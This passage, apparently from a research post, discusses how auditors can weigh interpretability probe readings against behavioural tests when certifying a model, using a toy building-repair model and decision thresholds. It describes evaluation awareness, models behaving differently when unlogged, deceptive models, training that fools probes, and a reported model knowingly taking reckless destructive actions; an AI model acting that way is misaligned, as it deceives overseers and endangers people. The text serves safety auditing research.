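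Evaluators could get a better, direct measurement by steering the model to suppress its awareness of the test and then repeating the audit. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's earlier work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The repeated audit would produce behavioural evidence, but it would require access to the model's internals and the usual control with random vectors.

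Adding more evaluators doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a critique of an earlier Anthropic card, points out that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A single AI judge that scores both transcripts and internal readings could create the same problem.

### Two standards from philosophy

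Before weighing a reading against behaviour, an auditor needs to know what the reading represents. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property of the input:

1. Information: a probe can predict the property on new inputs.
2. Use: reducing that information, while leaving other information alone, makes the model do its task worse in the expected way.
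3. Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about an input, and correcting them improves the output in the expected way.

The words "in the expected way" exclude general damage. For example, if a model loses information about whether a subject is singular, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. A switch from "is" to "was" wouldn't count, because that is a change of tense.

The third criterion suggests a test for the repair model. Suppose a tenant writes that the alarm keeps chirping and everyone has a headache, and the model does nothing. It may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected it but given it too little weight. An experimenter can replace the danger component of the activation with its value from a message about a leak that the model did detect. If the model now orders the repair, it had probably misrepresented the danger. If it still does nothing,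 danger may have too little weight in its decisions, or the edit may have missed the representation it uses. In the toy formula U = r − k·s, the test helps distinguish an error in s from a low k.

But a model could meet all three of Harding's criteria for representing danger without having any moral commitment. Harding judges whether a model uses a representation relative to a task and a measure of output quality, and the experimenter chooses both. If the task is avoiding expensive complaints, a model that only minimises costs can pass.

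Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for treating a representation as a belief. They can be adapted to a moral commitment:

| Requirement | For a belief | For the repair model's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer | Readings match the dispositions of test models trained to have or lack the commitment |
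| Coherence | Rewording preserves the reading, and negation reverses it | Putting safety before savings and putting savings before safety get opposite readings, however worded |
| Uniformity | The same decoding works for cities, numbers and people | The same decoding works for gas, fire and damp, with or without tools, watched or unwatched |
| Use | The model relies on the belief to choose its output | The model protects tenants because of the commitment, even at a cost |

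Accuracy is hard to test. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" from accuracy tests because nobody can supply an agreed answer. For commitments, the only available labels come from deliberately trained models. Coherence is also hard to achieve. In their earlier experiments, an existing method for training truth probes scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% after they added negated sentences.

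The use requirement has to be stricter for a commitment than for a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as a truthful one. Better performance can therefore be evidence that a model uses a belief, whatever its aims. An auditor testing for a commitment wants to know those aims, so an intervention shows use only if it changes whom the model's choices benefit.

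They leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. A commitment must be stable by definition, so the probe reading and its effect on the model's choices would have to persist through long conversations.

For representations of truth, the results are fairly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the four requirements and found high accuracy in large models. Steering along the probe directions reliably changed behaviour, and training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for a moral commitment.

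### When a bad reading should override good behaviour

Overriding good behaviour need not mean declaring the model flawed. It can mean delaying release, restricting what the model may do, or testing further. How much evidence this takes depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose releasing a flawed model costs c times as much as holding back a sound one, and p is the probability that the model is flawed. Holding it back is better when

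c × p > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + c)

With c = 10, the threshold is 9.1%. In the example above, a model that passed its behavioural tests had a 6.3% chance of being flawed, which is below the threshold, so the developer would release it. A bad reading raised that chance to 49% with the better probe and 12% with the worse one. Both are above the threshold, so even a probe that shares most of the tests' blind spots can justify delaying the release.

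Whether a probe reading should count for more than behaviour depends on the probe's false-alarm rate. To show that the probe flags at most 5% of sound models, an auditor must test it on about 60 sound models and get no false alarms. If a few of those models were secretly flawed and the probe flagged them, the auditor would overestimate the false-alarm rate, which is safer than underestimating it. The auditor must also rule out confounds such as benchmark format, fiction and emotional charge, and choose the probe and its threshold before seeing the result.

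Another condition is that a flawed model could have produced the same good behaviour. A probe reading can easily outweigh good conduct in a few recognisable tests. Two years of good conduct in managing real tenancies would be much harder to dismiss, especially if the model ordered expensive repairs when it had no selfish reason to do so and no reason to think anyone was checking.

A delay doesn't require evidence that what the probe measures affects the model's choices, but a lasting verdict does. The reading can help testers find that evidence. If the probe gives bad readings only when the logs are off, testers should concentrate on unlogged repairs and try interventions there. The developer shouldn't simply retrain the model until the reading improves, because training could change the activations that the probe reads without changing how the model treats tenants.

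### When a good reading should excuse bad or missing behavioural evidence

Some situations are too dangerous or too rare to test a model's behaviour in, so relying on a probe for them is reasonable in principle. If the better probe in the example passed 30% of all flawed models, a good reading without any behavioural tests would reduce the chance of a flaw from 10% to 3.4%, compared with 6.3% after a pass on the behavioural tests alone. But it is difficult to show that the 30% holds in situations where nobody can check.

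It is much harder for a good probe reading to outweigh bad behaviour. In the example, 9 sound models and 40 flawed ones fail the behavioural tests, so a model that fails has an 82% chance of being flawed. If the probe passes 30% of those flawed models, a good reading lowers that chance only to 58%. Lowering it to 6.3%, the same as for a model that passes the behavioural tests, would require a probe that passes at most 1.4% of these flawed models. To show that a probe meets this limit, it would have to be tested on about 200 flawed models that failed the behavioural tests and catch them all.

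A good reading also makes a broader claim than a bad one. A bad reading can come from a single persona or situation, but a good reading is supposed to show that there is nothing to find anywhere. Nanda's post raises this difficulty for deception: however much of a model researchers have understood, they may have missed the part that matters. Before a good reading could excuse bad or missing behavioural evidence, the auditor would therefore need all of the following:

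1. A miss rate measured on enough independent flawed models, including some whose flaws nobody planted.
2. Readings from every persona and every type of situation that the certificate covers.
3. Interventions showing that the representation changes the model's choices in the right direction, even when the right choice is expensive.
4. An independent party that chose the probe and threshold in advance, and a developer that didn't train the model against them.

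For bad behaviour, the auditor would also need an explanation of what went wrong, which Harding's third test could provide. If the repair model ignored the chirping alarm but ordered the repair once the experimenter corrected its representation of danger, it had probably failed to recognise the danger. This would be some defence of the model's commitment, but it wouldn't justify letting the model manage the building, since the tenants would be in danger either way.

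A strong harm reading alone would make the failure look worse. Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, as it acts, that these actions are transgressive. If the repair model were similarly aware, an accurate harm reading would rule out the excuse that it hadn't recognised the leak.
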